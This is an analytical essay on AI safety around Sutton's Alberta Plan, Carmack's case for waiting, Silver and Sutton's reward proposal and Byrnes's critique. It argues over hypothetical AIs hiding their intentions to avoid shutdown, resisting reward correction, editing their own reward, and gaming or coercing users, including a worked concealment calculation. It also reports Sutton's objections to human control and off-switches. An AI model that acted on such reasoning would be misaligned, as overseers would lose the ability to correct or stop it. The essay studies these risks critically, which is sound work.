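Sutton proposes cooperation instead of control, modelled on human society. He presented the idea in June 2023 at a University of Toronto conference, where the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield moderated his discussion with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google. As Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued that people mostly live together in peace despite having different goals, and that AIs could do the same, so their values need not match ours perfectly.

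In Singapore, Sutton said that people who grow up where it is not rational to cooperate will not cooperate, and he expects the same of AI. He therefore wants to change the world in which AIs live instead of changing the AIs. This is a safety proposal that relies on incentives.

Incentives of this kind work well between parties of similar strength, because each has something to offer and can retaliate. Suppose an AI earns an average of 10 units of reward per step by trading with people, and would earn 12 if it seized everything they owned. If it tries and fails, people shut it down and it earns nothing from then on. An attempt is worth 6 on average if the chance of failure is one half, so the AI does better by trading. It is worth 11.4 if the chance is one in twenty, and the AI does better by attacking whenever the chance is below one in six. Losses during the fight would make no difference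 to an agent that maximises its average reward, because they are temporary.

The figures are invented and assume that the AI's reward ignores how people fare, but they show why Sutton's comparison with human society is risky. As an AI grows stronger relative to us, it has less to fear from attacking us, even if its goals stay the same. People could try to keep cooperation attractive by making trade more profitable, roughly as Sutton recommends, but a superintelligent AI that could do every job better than a person might find little to buy from us.

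Byrnes gives the example of Europeans who arrived in the Americas. They could have profited from peaceful trade with the people already living there, but they could profit even more by killing or enslaving them and taking their land and goods. Many did, often after signing treaties and accepting help. Byrnes also warns that when cooperation is in an agent's interest in 95 per cent of situations, people tend to assume it will cooperate in the other 5 per cent too. Most humans would, because they care about norms and about each other for their own sake, but an agent without such motives would have no reason to.

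In Toronto, Agüera y Arcas took a more hopeful view of history, saying that there are virtually no recorded cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. He also criticised the habit of equating intelligence with dominance. Sutton agreed and said he aimed to find approaches that avoid dominance. Agüera y Arcas is right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring a wish to dominate. But his historical claim is hard to accept, since humans have wiped out many species, including the dodo and the great auk. They mostly did it without hatred, by hunting them for food or feathers or by bringing in animals that ate their eggs.

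A defender of Sutton could argue that institutions would protect humans. Courts and police protect people who couldn't defend themselves, and strong individuals obey the law partly because they need it too. If superintelligent AIs came to rely on a system of property rights to settle their own disputes, they might respect human property as well, for fear that an exception would weaken the system. This could work, but it depends on the AIs seeing humans as members of the system. Human societies have often run reliable courts for some of their inhabitants while treating others as property.

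Humans cooperate with the weak, sometimes making great sacrifices to do so. Byrnes points to pets, zoo animals and retired parents. Working adults could easily take their possessions, but look after them instead because they like having them around. If the strong treat the weak well mainly when they care about them, then Sutton's peaceful society of humans and superintelligent AIs requires AIs that care about humans, which is the goal of alignment research.

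### Servants, citizens and children

Sutton also objects to control on moral grounds. In Toronto he said it would be arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and asked who should have the authority to choose an AI's goals. Rifat reports that Sutton thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves, and that in some contexts it might be more fitting to think of an AI as a citizen than as a tool.

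Sutton later compared AI to a child, asking a *Wall Street Journal* interviewer whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child that did the wrong thing, as Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Sutton complained that much of the discussion about AI just assumes that people should want to control it.

The comparison is persuasive if the AI, unlike a dishwasher, can be harmed or wronged. If a future agent had experiences and plans that mattered to it, keeping it in permanent servitude would be a serious moral wrong, and its owners would have a motive to deny that. Sutton doesn't show that an agent trained on reward would have these. He told Patel that an animal's reward is to avoid pain and acquire pleasure, but a number in a computer could play the same role in learning without the agent feeling anything.

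Even if an AI did count morally, it wouldn't follow that nobody should be able to stop it. Police can arrest free citizens, courts can lock them up, and doctors lose their licences if they endanger patients. Children have less freedom until they have shown some judgement. The button in Sutton's example is disturbing because turning off a child would kill it, whereas the operators of a computer agent could save its state, investigate the problem and restart it. An AI with rights might be entitled to a fair hearing and a prompt restart, but it is less clear that it would be entitled to be unstoppable.

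The designers of an RL agent also bear more responsibility than parents do, because they choose the agent's reward, while parents cannot choose the basic drives a child is born with. Evolution has given most children some capacity for affection and guilt. If designers give no thought to how an agent will treat people, it may have no concern for them at all.

Sutton told the Toronto audience that the autonomy he had in mind would not apply to all AI systems, and gave self-driving vehicles as an exception. He apparently offered no test for deciding which systems should be autonomous, and an agent that never stops learning could make one necessary. A household robot might begin as a tool and, after years of setting its own subtasks, become something he would call a citizen. Somebody would have to judge when that had happened, and keep control of the robot until then. The Alberta Plan's methods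 are general, so engineers could use them in cars, prostheses and power stations. People ought to control all of these even by Sutton's standards, but the plan contains no work on how to control them either.

Sutton also uses the comparison with children to discuss people's attitudes to AI. He told Patel that people can choose to regard AIs as their offspring and take pride in them, or to regard them as strangers and be horrified. He said their arrival would be the fourth great stage of the universe, after the formation of stars from dust, of planets, and of life. Parents often accept that their children will outlive and surpass them, so thinking of AIs as offspring may help some people feel calmer about the future. But regarding an agent as one's child does not change what it will do.

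### Patel's objection and Sutton's answer

Patel raised this problem in the interview, saying that Nazis were humans too, and that if we expected the next generation to be Nazis, we would worry about handing power to them. Sutton replied that most people already have little influence, for example over who controls nuclear weapons. He added that people's attitudes to change depend on how good they think the present is, and that he thinks it is pretty bad.

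Patel answered that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that someone living under the tsar could have been sure Russia needed change and still have wanted to know what kind before supporting it. Sutton agreed that people should be concerned about the future and try to make it good, but he warned against feeling entitled to have things always go humans' way because they were here first. He thinks it is aggressive to insist that the whole future develop as one wants, because other people want something different and conflict will result. He considers it better to work on local goals, such as one's own life and family.

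Patel then used the comparison with children to argue against Sutton. He said that good parents don't plan for their son to become president, but they try to give their children sound values so that they will behave decently if they ever gain power, and that people could do the same for AI. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but said that parents can still teach their children to be honest or to refuse to take part in something harmful.

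Sutton said that this was "all good" and added that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, which he called a very important point. He also said that children will still develop values that seem strange to their parents and grandparents.

This is close to a concession, because if teaching an AI to be honest is a reasonable aim, somebody has to find out how to do it. For the Alberta Plan's agent, that would probably mean finding a reward that makes honesty worthwhile even when nobody could catch the agent lying. Sutton's doubt about universal values is a good argument against fixing the whole future in advance, but a weak one against teaching honesty, which people with very different religions and politics want from their children.

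His demand that change be voluntary implies more than he seems to have noticed, because a change is voluntary only if people can refuse it. Suppose a family doesn't want an AI to run its household, or a town doesn't want a data centre on its farmland. If the AIs are far more powerful than the people, a refusal will count only if the AIs respect it or the people can still enforce it. The first would require alignment and the second would require human control. It is also difficult to see how succession as a whole could be voluntary if it will happen whatever people decide.

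Sutton himself worries about bad values when the possible victims are AIs. Earlier in the interview, he imagined an AI sending out a copy of itself to study something, perhaps a new game or Indonesia, and then taking the copy's knowledge back into its own mind. He warned that this would be dangerous because that knowledge might contain viruses or "hidden goals" that could change or destroy the AI, and he expects the problem to become a big concern. The AI would need a way to examine what another agent had learned before trusting it. People who hand power to a learning agent need the same thing, and a method that worked for one would probably help the other.

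### Whether Sutton accepts human extinction

Critics often accuse Sutton of wanting humans to die out. He denies it, and Byrnes, who disagrees with him about almost everything else here, thinks he is "mistaken rather than omnicidal". Byrnes's explanation draws on the two options described above. If Sutton believes that the only alternative to a dangerous race is a permanent dictatorship, he could think human extinction would be bad and still prefer the race, even though it might well lead to extinction. He could then say sincerely that he was not arguing for extinction.

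This fits Sutton's speeches about centralised control, but it fits some of his other remarks less well. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he thought "it would be OK" for them to go. He didn't mention dictatorship there. His condition was that something better would take our place. He told Lovely that biological extinction was "not the point", because human understanding and consciousness could go on without "meat humans". It seems that he doesn't hope for extinction but could accept it if the successors carried on what he values most in humanity.

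That position gives Sutton a strong reason to care what the successors are like. The four-step argument doesn't guarantee that they will be conscious, curious or interested in understanding anything. An agent could be very good at gaining resources and use them only to move clothes in and out of a basket forever. If it replaced humanity, the understanding that Sutton hopes to preserve would be lost too.

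Sutton's remarks about value are also in tension with each other. When Patel suggested giving AIs good values, Sutton doubted that people could agree on any. Yet he speaks of the best universe and of good and bad outcomes, all of which require some standard. Landymore similarly criticizes successionists in general for treating humanity as expendable while giving it a vital role in the cosmos as the stepping stone to something greater.

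Other replies have been more hostile. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, told Lovely that people with views like Sutton's want to play dice with humanity. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* classes Sutton as an "AI collaborationist", calls him a particularly egregious example, and complains that he gained a partnership with Keen Technologies when he should have been shunned. Bengio's comparison to dice is apt, since nobody knows which successors we would get. Calling Sutton a "collaborationist" is less helpful, because it presupposes that AI is an enemy power, which he disputes, and gives people persuaded by his arguments no reason to change their minds.

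*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) more usefully treats successionism as one way humanity could stop setting its own goals. People could give up control because a popular ideology had persuaded them to, although they usually picture losing it as something machines do to them against their will. The paper distinguishes successionists who oppose human suffering from those with more extreme views, such as the founders of Way of the Future, a church set up in 2015 to worship an AI godhead. It notes that even the moderate position allows for the replacement of humanity.

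Sutton rejects the idea that people would be giving up control. The Trajectory's podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (2024) is subtitled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". He is right about humanity as a whole, which has never had a plan and has stumbled into world wars that few people wanted. But people do have much smaller kinds of control, and these are valuable. Pilots can take over from an autopilot, patients can refuse treatment, and voters can sometimes remove a government. An off switch on a household robot is the same kind of control, and all of these are close to the local goals that Sutton told Patel people should pursue.

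### What would justify leaving safety out

If Sutton's prediction is true, it is a reason for a programme building powerful agents to do more safety research, because the agents will one day be beyond correction and their goals by then will matter enormously. The prediction would justify leaving safety research out only if research could not affect those goals, and Sutton has not argued that. Inevitability is also open to dispute. Rifat lists among the points of agreement in Toronto that technological progress can look inevitable when it is not, and that culture and individual decisions can change its course.

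His value judgements justify different things. Someone who thinks it wrong to keep capable minds in permanent servitude has a reason not to work on ways of doing so. That reason doesn't apply to studying how to give such minds good values, how to recognise them, or how to control machines that are only tools. Someone who dislikes central authority has a reason to publish safety methods for everyone to use, and someone who prefers voluntary change has a reason to make sure that people can say no.

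The omission would be fully justified by the value judgement that whatever the most intelligent agents turn out to want is good, or at least better than anything people would have chosen for them. Sutton sometimes comes close to this view. In a lecture in Singapore he called the outcome of AI development an "unalloyed good", and the Alberta Plan's sentence about consequences expresses a similar conviction. But three months after the lecture he told Patel that some successions would be bad, which contradicts this view.

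## The case that safety can wait or can be learned from experience

Someone could reject everything Sutton says about succession and still think the Alberta Plan was right to leave safety out. They might think that nobody can do useful safety work on an agent that doesn't exist yet, or that an agent that learns from experience can learn to behave well the way it learns everything else, with people correcting it as it goes. John Carmack, Sutton's partner at Keen Technologies until July 2026, has argued for waiting. Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, have written a paper that proposes a way to correct an agent's goals through experience.

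### Carmack's reasons for waiting

In 2022, the year he founded Keen, Carmack said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that work on AI safety was "just premature" and that he wouldn't put any of his own money into it. He thought people would have time for these debates once they knew roughly what they were debating.

He was fairly specific about when to start. Someone would first have to build an AI comparable to a toddler with a learning disability, able to interact with a favourite TV show or video game and to learn in a recognisably human way. Engineers could then study the AI itself. Unlike human teachers, they could go back to an earlier saved version if a lesson went badly, and they could teach two copies differently and compare the results. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, a 2023 interview, he again spoke of sending in an army of engineers, developmental psychologists and scientists at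 this stage.

The approach works only if enough time passes between toddler-level AI and a dangerous system. Carmack expects it to, because he doesn't believe in a fast takeoff, in which AI would go from roughly human ability to overwhelming power almost at once. His reasons are mostly physical. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the first AGI would probably need thousands of GPUs, the chips that run most AI, and that data centres take years to build. The AI couldn't easily move elsewhere, because its builders would have tailored it to particular chips and the connections between them. Even a perfect hacker can open only a limited number of network connections per second, and an AI that spread itself over a million mobile phones might run at a thousandth of its normal speed.

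These are good reasons to doubt an overnight takeover, but AGIs could still spread quickly by ordinary commercial means. Carmack expects businesses to hire them as remote workers, at perhaps $1,000 an hour at first and $1 an hour after a couple of decades, as computing gets cheaper. They wouldn't need to hack anything, because customers would choose to run them. He also expects that when one entrepreneur tries something crazy and makes money, others will quickly follow. Once the toddler exists, he thinks the rest is "a done deal". If so, many engineers would be making it more capable from the day it appeared, and safety researchers who started on the same day might have less time than he suggests.

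The hardware argument also conflicts with the aims of Sutton's new company, Oak Lab. Carmack expects a slow takeoff largely because AGI will need scarce hardware, and his former colleagues are trying to remove that need. Constantin reports that Oak Lab's ultimate goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. A thousand data-centre chips at 700 watts each use enough electricity for 35,000 such agents. Nobody knows how to build such an agent, and it might need new kinds of chip that factories would take years to produce in quantity.

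Carmack acknowledged that he might be wrong. He said some people believe on principle that the work has to start early because AI will move too fast and society is slow to reach any consensus, and "maybe that's true."

The point at which Carmack would start work on safety may not be far off. In 2023 he told Dallas Innovates that he saw a 60 per cent chance of clear "signs of life" of AGI by 2030, and 95 per cent by 2050. Amii's announcement of his partnership with Sutton that September included documenting these signs of life in what the two hoped to do by 2030. If they had kept to that schedule, the time to start on safety would have come by 2030, but the announcement mentions no preparation for it. Taproot Edmonton's *Tech pioneers partner to create artificial general intelligence by 2030* (2023) doesn't mention any either. It reports Sutton calling it "truly audacious" for such a small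 team to compete with companies spending billions, and Carmack saying that success could make him a trillionaire.

### Preparing for a design that does not exist

The general argument for waiting is stronger than Carmack's forecast. Safety engineering usually depends on details nobody knows in advance. An engineer in 1890 who wanted to make air travel safe might have worked on hydrogen fires in balloons, and would have learned nothing about the metal fatigue that broke up the pressurised cabins of two Comet airliners in 1954. Early work can also do harm if it commits a field to the wrong assumptions or takes good researchers away from more useful work.

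Carmack's predictions show how easily safety research could be misdirected. In 2022 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AGI would not need a physical body, and that he would almost write off any competitor who made one central. By 2025, according to Amii, he was arguing that AI research had become too comfortable in turn-based simulations, and he had built his Atari-playing robot to deal with the messiness of the real world. A safety researcher who relied on his 2022 view would have spent three years preparing for a different kind of agent.

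Whether safety research can wait depends on how productive early work is compared with later work. Suppose the toddler arrives in 2030, a dangerous system follows in 2035, and making it safe takes ten years of research at the pace possible once there is something to study. Researchers who start in 2030 will finish in 2040, five years late. If they had started in 2022, they would have finished on time as long as those eight extra years produced five years' worth of progress, which means early work had to be at least five-eighths as productive as later work. If it was only a quarter as productive, they would have finished in 2038, which is still three years late but two years sooner than if they had waited.

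The dates are invented, but they show that Carmack's argument needs more than a slow takeoff. It also requires either that safety research can be done quickly or that early research is nearly worthless.

Early safety research on the Alberta Plan's agent is probably worth more than usual, because the plan already specifies some of the agent's most important features. The agent will maximise reward, never stop learning and set its own subtasks.

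Researchers can therefore already ask how to change the reward while the agent is running, or how long a safety test remains valid if the agent keeps learning afterward. They can test answers on very small agents, as the plan does with its own ideas, although the results might not carry over to a household robot.

Some safety research has to wait. Nobody can write a good tool for inspecting the features inside an Oak agent before knowing how the agent will build them, or observe how a fully trained agent treats people before one exists. Carmack's argument is sound for this kind of research, and a programme could reasonably postpone such research while working on safety problems that follow from choices it has already made.

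Choosing the reward is one of those problems. Carmack said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that "we will be in control of the reward signals", but he had no strong opinion on what they should be. He thought that the "master reward" above the rewards for particular tasks might be one of half a dozen insights still missing. If he is right, researchers will have to decide on the agent's overall goal before they can build the toddler.

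### Rewards that measure consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, suggest where such a reward could come from. They expect AI agents to learn mainly from their own experience, over months or years. They object to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method developers now use to train language models, in which people's judgements of a model's answers determine the reward. They call this "prejudgement" because people judge an answer before anyone has seen what it leads to. For example, an expert might approve a cake recipe after reading it, but Silver and Sutton would prefer the reward to depend on whether someone who ate the cake found it tasty.

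Their main reason is performance. If raters undervalue an idea because they don't understand it, an agent that learns from their ratings will never discover how good the idea is.

Silver and Sutton call a reward *grounded* if it comes from what happens in the environment. A health assistant might earn reward when its user's resting heart rate falls, and a language tutor when its student does well in an exam. There are a huge number of such signals, including profit, energy use and carbon dioxide levels. But one signal rarely captures what a person wants, and Silver and Sutton acknowledge that an agent pursuing a single signal doesn't seem like one that people could reliably steer.

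"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes using a neural network to compute the reward. The network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a single number. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The user also occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and the system uses these reports to adjust the network.

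Silver and Sutton describe this in words as a "bi-level optimisation process", meaning that one optimisation problem sits inside another. It can be written as follows:

Lower level: π(φ) = the policy π that maximises lim (T → ∞) (1/T) E[r(g₁, u; φ) + … + r(g_T, u; φ)]

Upper level: choose φ to maximise F(π(φ))

- g₁, g₂ and so on are the grounded signals at each step, such as heart rate and hours of sleep.
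- u is what the user has asked for.
- φ (phi) stands for the weights of the reward network, and r(g, u; φ) is the reward it computes with those weights.
- π is a policy, T is the number of steps, and E is the expected value.
- F(π(φ)) is the satisfaction the user reports, on average, when the agent follows the policy π(φ).

The paper doesn't specify how to add up rewards over time, so the lower level here uses the average reward per step, as the Alberta Plan does from step 5. In practice, both levels would run at the same time, with the agent learning continually and the network changing whenever the user gave feedback.

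### Two rounds of feedback

The fitness example shows how the two levels work together. Suppose the reward network is just a weighted sum:

r = a × (extra steps per day, in thousands) + b × (fall in resting heart rate, in beats per minute) + c × (extra hours of sleep)

Here φ consists of the three weights a, b and c, which all start at 1. The agent has found three exercise plans and can predict the effect of each one.

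| Plan | Extra steps (thousands) | Fall in heart rate | Extra sleep (hours) | Reward at first | Reward after round 1 | Reward after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-evening runs | 8 | 4 | −1.5 | 10.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Brisk walks | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4.25 |
| Short walks and an early bedtime | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 4.5 |

At first the agent recommends late-evening runs, which earn the most reward. The user follows the advice, sleeps badly, and rates their satisfaction 3 out of 10. In this first round of feedback, the system raises the weight on sleep, c, from 1 to 4. Brisk walks now earn more than evening runs, so the agent changes its advice.

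The user is happier and reports a 6, but complains of sore knees. None of the three signals measures knee pain. In the second round, the system lowers a, the weight on steps, to 0.25, because walking less would probably help. Short walks and an early bedtime now score slightly higher than the other options, and the user reports an 8.

This is an attractive way to set a goal because the user never had to work out how many steps an hour of sleep is worth, and two short complaints redirected everything the agent did afterwards. But the correction for the knees was crude. The agent has learned to recommend fewer steps, but it could still recommend a hundred squats a day if they lowered the user's heart rate.

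Feedback is also noisy, since a person may give a low score after an argument at work. Oak Lab's research on learning algorithms might help with this. Constantin explains that standard training methods adjust all of a network's weights in response to each error, so the network picks up a lot of noise, whereas the company's NetworkIDBD gives credit only to signals that predict something. A reward network would need to be similarly selective when learning from a few unreliable scores.

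The agent might resist having its reward corrected. Under the original weights, switching from evening runs to brisk walks loses 2.5 a day, so an agent that judged the future by those weights would have a reason to stop the user from complaining. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton offer another interpretation of the design, in which human feedback is the agent's single overall reward and the network's output is an internal reward that helps to earn it. Such an agent has no reason to resist the change, but it has a reason to get high scores by any means, including flattery. It would be well equipped to do so, because the world model in the paper's health example predicts future conversations with the user as well as heart rate and sleep. Byrnes considers the technical alignment problem unsolved under this proposal.

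### The benefits and risks that Silver and Sutton list

Silver and Sutton discuss safety in a passage on consequences, and they thank Rohin Shah, who is listed first on DeepMind's safety plan, for comments on their paper. They claim three safety benefits for agents that learn from experience.

Agents that keep learning can adapt when the world changes. A fixed system may go on behaving as its designers intended in conditions they never foresaw, such as a pandemic or the failure of an important piece of hardware. A learning agent could also notice when its behaviour was upsetting people and change it. A household robot, for example, could stop vacuuming at midnight even if nobody had forbidden it. But noticing distress only helps if the reward gives the agent a reason to avoid causing it. Adaptation can also work against people. Silver and Sutton give the example of an agent that learns to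 circumvent malfunctioning hardware. A limiter that slows a robot down near children could reduce its reward much as a faulty motor would, so the robot might learn to circumvent that too.

People can correct a bad reward bit by bit. Silver and Sutton cite the thought experiment of an AI that uses up everything on Earth to make paperclips. In their design, signs of human concern would change the reward before that happened. They compare this to how people set goals for each other and revise them when someone games the system, and they add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

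This argument works for mistakes that are visible, slow and reversible. If a household robot makes one decision a minute and its owner gives feedback once a week, it makes 10,080 decisions between corrections. That hardly matters if the robot is folding towels badly, but it matters much more in another of the paper's examples, where an assistant uses reports of headache pain to improve the medication it recommends. An addictive painkiller could get excellent reports for weeks, and the feedback would turn negative only once the user was dependent on the drug.

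The third benefit is that physical experience takes time. Even if AI designs a new drug, the trials can't finish overnight, and Silver and Sutton think this may act as a natural brake on how fast AI can improve itself. Like Carmack's point about data centres, this is plausible for anything that depends on the physical world, but it gives little protection where experience is digital. Silver and Sutton's leading example of learning from experience is digital. AlphaProof, a mathematics program from DeepMind, started with around 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof system.

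"Welcome to the Era of Experience" also lists several risks. Agents could take people's jobs. The danger of misuse may grow when agents can pursue long-term goals on their own. By default, people will have fewer opportunities to step in, which "requires a high bar of trust and responsibility". Agents that stop thinking in human terms may also be harder to interpret.

The last two risks weaken the second benefit. People can correct a reward only if they notice that something is wrong and can act on it, and Silver and Sutton expect both to become harder. They conclude that further research is "surely required" to make the transition safe. Their paper is therefore a poor defence of leaving safety research out of the programme, though it gives a reason to think such research could succeed.

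### How far this goes beyond the Alberta Plan

The Alberta Plan takes the reward as given and has no mechanism for correcting it while the agent is running. Three years later, Sutton, who co-wrote the plan, published *Welcome to the Era of Experience* with Silver. That paper treats a misaligned reward as something to expect and describes a way to fix it during operation. This is a substantial change, even though the paper presents the idea only as a sketch of one possible approach and reports no experiments with it.

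The proposal also suits Sutton's politics. He doubts that everyone could agree on any values, and the proposal doesn't require them to, because each user shapes the reward of their own agent. This leaves out people who are affected by an agent but don't own it. A landlord, for example, might be pleased with an agent that raised his income by harassing tenants until they left. The paper refers to "indications of human concern" without specifying whose concern should count, or what should happen when an agent satisfies its user but not the other people it affects.

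Engineers could probably add a reward network to the plan's agent without altering any of the twelve steps, because the agent's algorithms work the same way wherever the reward comes from. The agent would treat a change in the network like any other change in its environment, and the plan's methods are meant to track such changes.

The difficulty would come from what the agent had already learned. An Oak agent builds its options and value function around the reward it has been receiving. If it had spent months perfecting an option for getting its user out on evening runs, it would still have that option after the first round of feedback, and might keep using it until it learned how little reward the runs now brought. That might take a day or a year, depending on how fast the agent learned and how many of its other options relied on this one.

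Researchers could start to measure how quickly an agent responds to a changed reward with the queuing problem from step 6, where the agent's reward is the priority of each customer it serves. An operator could change the rewards for different priorities while the agent is running and record how long the agent takes to change which customers it accepts.

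## The case that reward-driven agents have an unsolved alignment problem

In the queuing problem, an operator can easily change the agent's reward because the agent does not model operators. Steven Byrnes argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, his April 2025 reply to Silver and Sutton, that a much more capable agent would anticipate the change and might prevent it. He also argues that nobody yet knows how to write a reward that would make such an agent safe.

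Like them, Byrnes expects the most powerful AI to come from RL agents, not language models. A physicist by training and now a research fellow at Astera, he works full-time on aligning agents that combine an actor, a critic and a learned model of the world, as the Alberta Plan's design does. His July 2026 FAQ, *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*, lists the groups trying to build AGI "in the maximally terrifying way", including Sutton's Oak Lab, Silver's company Ineffable Intelligence and his own employer, Astera.

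Byrnes treats alignment as the question of what code to write if you want an agent to care about something. Even setting aside the hard cases, such as people who don't know what they want, he thinks nobody can reliably avoid creating an agent that is waiting for a chance to murder its programmers.

### Planning with a learned value function

Specification gaming is familiar to anyone who has trained RL agents. In the racing game CoastRunners, an agent racked up points by driving its boat in circles while on fire instead of following the course. Goal misgeneralisation is harder to picture. In Byrnes's explanation, a planning agent has to rate a plan before any reward arrives, so it uses its value function. The value function usually agrees with the reward in familiar situations, but it may be badly wrong about a plan unlike anything the agent has tried.

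Byrnes's clearest example is the many people who refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts, even though the drug would strongly trigger the brain's reward system. Some alcoholics go further and take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. In effect, they change their own reward to match what they already value. This ability would be worrying in an AI agent whose designers rely on the reward to shape its goals.

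Suppose a household robot's reward includes a penalty for injuring a pet, but the robot has only worked in homes without pets. The penalty has never applied, so it has not affected the robot's value function. If the robot learned how to edit its own reward, it might delete the penalty to keep it from interfering with later plans. If the robot then injured a cat, it would receive no penalty to correct its behavior.

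### Why correction should stop working

Developers handle such problems today with what Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop". They train the agent and watch what it does. If they don't like the result, they turn the agent off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. With the boat, they might add rewards for passing points along the course.

The loop works because the programmers can always make another correction. In one experiment, a student used simulated evolution to produce a program for playing five-in-a-row on an endless board. The winning program requested moves so far away that its opponent ran out of memory and crashed. This was harmless because the program had no information about the world outside the game and couldn't stop the student from fixing the flaw.

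Byrnes expects the loop to fail once an agent can plan well in the real world. A good planner prepares for obstacles, much as you would pack a lunch if you thought the cafeteria might be closed. If the agent's goal differs from what its programmers want, they are an obstacle too, because they may shut it down or change it. The agent doesn't need to hate them or fear death. For example, an agent might value reaching its goal at 100 and being stopped at 0. If it acts openly, people have a 30 per cent chance of stopping it. Hiding its intentions takes extra effort, which it values at −5.

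Acting openly: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70

Concealing: 100 − 5 = 95

An agent that picks the higher number will conceal what it is doing. However, the sum makes several assumptions:

- Concealment always works. If people still had a chance of more than 25 per cent of catching the agent, openness would be the better choice.
- The agent gives honesty no value of its own. If deceiving people cost it more than another 25, it would act openly.
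- The agent judges the future by its present goal, so it sees no benefit in being changed to pursue a better one.
- The agent understands people well enough to predict what they would do.

The 30 per cent chance of being stopped also depends on how bad the goal is. If people would rarely object and the chance was only 3 per cent, openness would be worth 97 and concealment 95, so the agent would have no reason to hide anything. The calculation therefore shows that correction is least reliable when an agent is capable and its goal is badly wrong, which is when people need it most. It doesn't show that every capable RL agent will deceive people. Under the Alberta Plan's average-reward objective, the one-off loss of 5 wouldn't count, which makes concealment slightly more attractive.

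Even if weaker agents try to deceive people first and do it badly, researchers may not be able to use the extra time to find a remedy. Byrnes grants in the 2026 FAQ that people may well see the bad behaviour in time, but he doubts that they will know how to fix it. They might keep adjusting the agent until they no longer caught it hiding anything, and then believe they had solved the problem. The adjustments could remove the motive to deceive, or leave an agent that deceives more skilfully.

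Byrnes adds that researchers have had ruthless RL agents to study for decades and still haven't solved the problem. This argument is less persuasive, because a program that plays five-in-a-row has no concept of a person, so nobody could have used it to learn how to make an agent care about people. An agent like Carmack's artificial toddler would be a far better subject. But Byrnes is right that researchers can see a failure without knowing what code would prevent it. He also expects developers to make plenty of money from agents in the meantime, so commercial success wouldn't show that they had solved the problem.

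### Indifference as the default

The calculation about concealment matters only if an agent's goal conflicts with what people want. Byrnes thinks it will by default, because a reinforcement learning agent won't care about people unless its reward makes it do so.

He asks readers to imagine seeing a man called Ahmed in a queue. They learn that Ahmed wants ice cream, that queuing gets him some, and that nobody minds, but this gives them no reason to join the queue unless they already want ice cream. In the same way, a household robot might learn to recognise exactly when its owner is in pain, but that knowledge alone would give it no reason to help. An agent can also use such knowledge to do harm, as hunters do when they use their understanding of what their prey wants to kill it.

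This seems strange to most people because their innate drives make kindness and fitting in rewarding. Byrnes calls an agent without such drives a "sociopath", meaning that it does not care whether people live or die except where this affects its other goals.

Language models also behave kindly much of the time, and Byrnes accepts this as some evidence that they are not secretly ruthless. Developers first train them to predict human writing, and a model's prediction of the next word is also its output. If people usually respond to a sad message with sympathy, the model will too, without needing a goal of imitating them.

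An RL agent has no such direct route from observing behaviour to producing it. When it watches someone comfort a child, it can learn to predict the sights and sounds, but its own actions are motor commands, not sights and sounds. Humans do copy one another, but Byrnes says this is because they want to. You become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. Nobody trains the Alberta Plan's agent to reproduce human behaviour before it starts to pursue reward, so it would lack the most reassuring feature of language models.

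In February 2026, Byrnes repeated this forecast in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). A reader of that post pointed out that developers are using more and more RL on language models, and that optimists expect these models to keep human-like goals because they began by imitating humans. Byrnes thinks the added RL is making them more ruthless. If the optimists are right, that would be a reason to build agents on top of language models, but it wouldn't make an agent that learns only from its own reward any safer.

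Byrnes goes too far when he says that people could be "all-but-certain" that a kind-seeming agent was pretending, because nobody has built an agent of this type that could pretend. It is much easier to accept his more modest claim that designers can't expect an agent to care about people if they never gave it a reason to.

### The fitness agent and its tracker

Silver and Sutton's example of an agent that improves its user's fitness shows how a reasonable-looking reward could go wrong. Byrnes points out that "steps taken" might mean steps registered on a wearable tracker, so the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. Seventy shakes a minute would add about 100,000 steps a day. Even after the two rounds of feedback described earlier, when each extra thousand steps adds only 0.25 to the reward, the shaker would add 25 a day, compared with 4.5 for the best honest plan.

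If the user noticed and the system reduced the weight on steps to zero, the agent could turn to sleep, which earns 4 per extra hour. Secretly drugging the user to add four hours would earn 16. A more powerful agent could force the user to exercise and prevent them from turning it off. An agent rewarded for its user's score in a Spanish exam might bribe or threaten the examiner, or spend five years acquiring money in case it proved useful for teaching Spanish.

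Silver and Sutton would object that their proposal includes a second level, in which user feedback changes the reward. Byrnes imagines a system that can combine 100 signals in any proportion. He says that if every combination would make a powerful agent dangerous, the whole range is a "100-dimensional snake pit" and choosing cleverly within it doesn't help.

The three-signal example supports him. The agent gains by faking a high reading on any signal with a positive weight and a low reading on any signal with a negative one. Only setting every weight to zero removes the motive to cheat, and that also removes the motive to do anything useful. A weak agent couldn't fake the readings, so the same weights might work very well until the agent became more capable. If its real objective were the user's feedback, it could coerce the user as well as flatter them.

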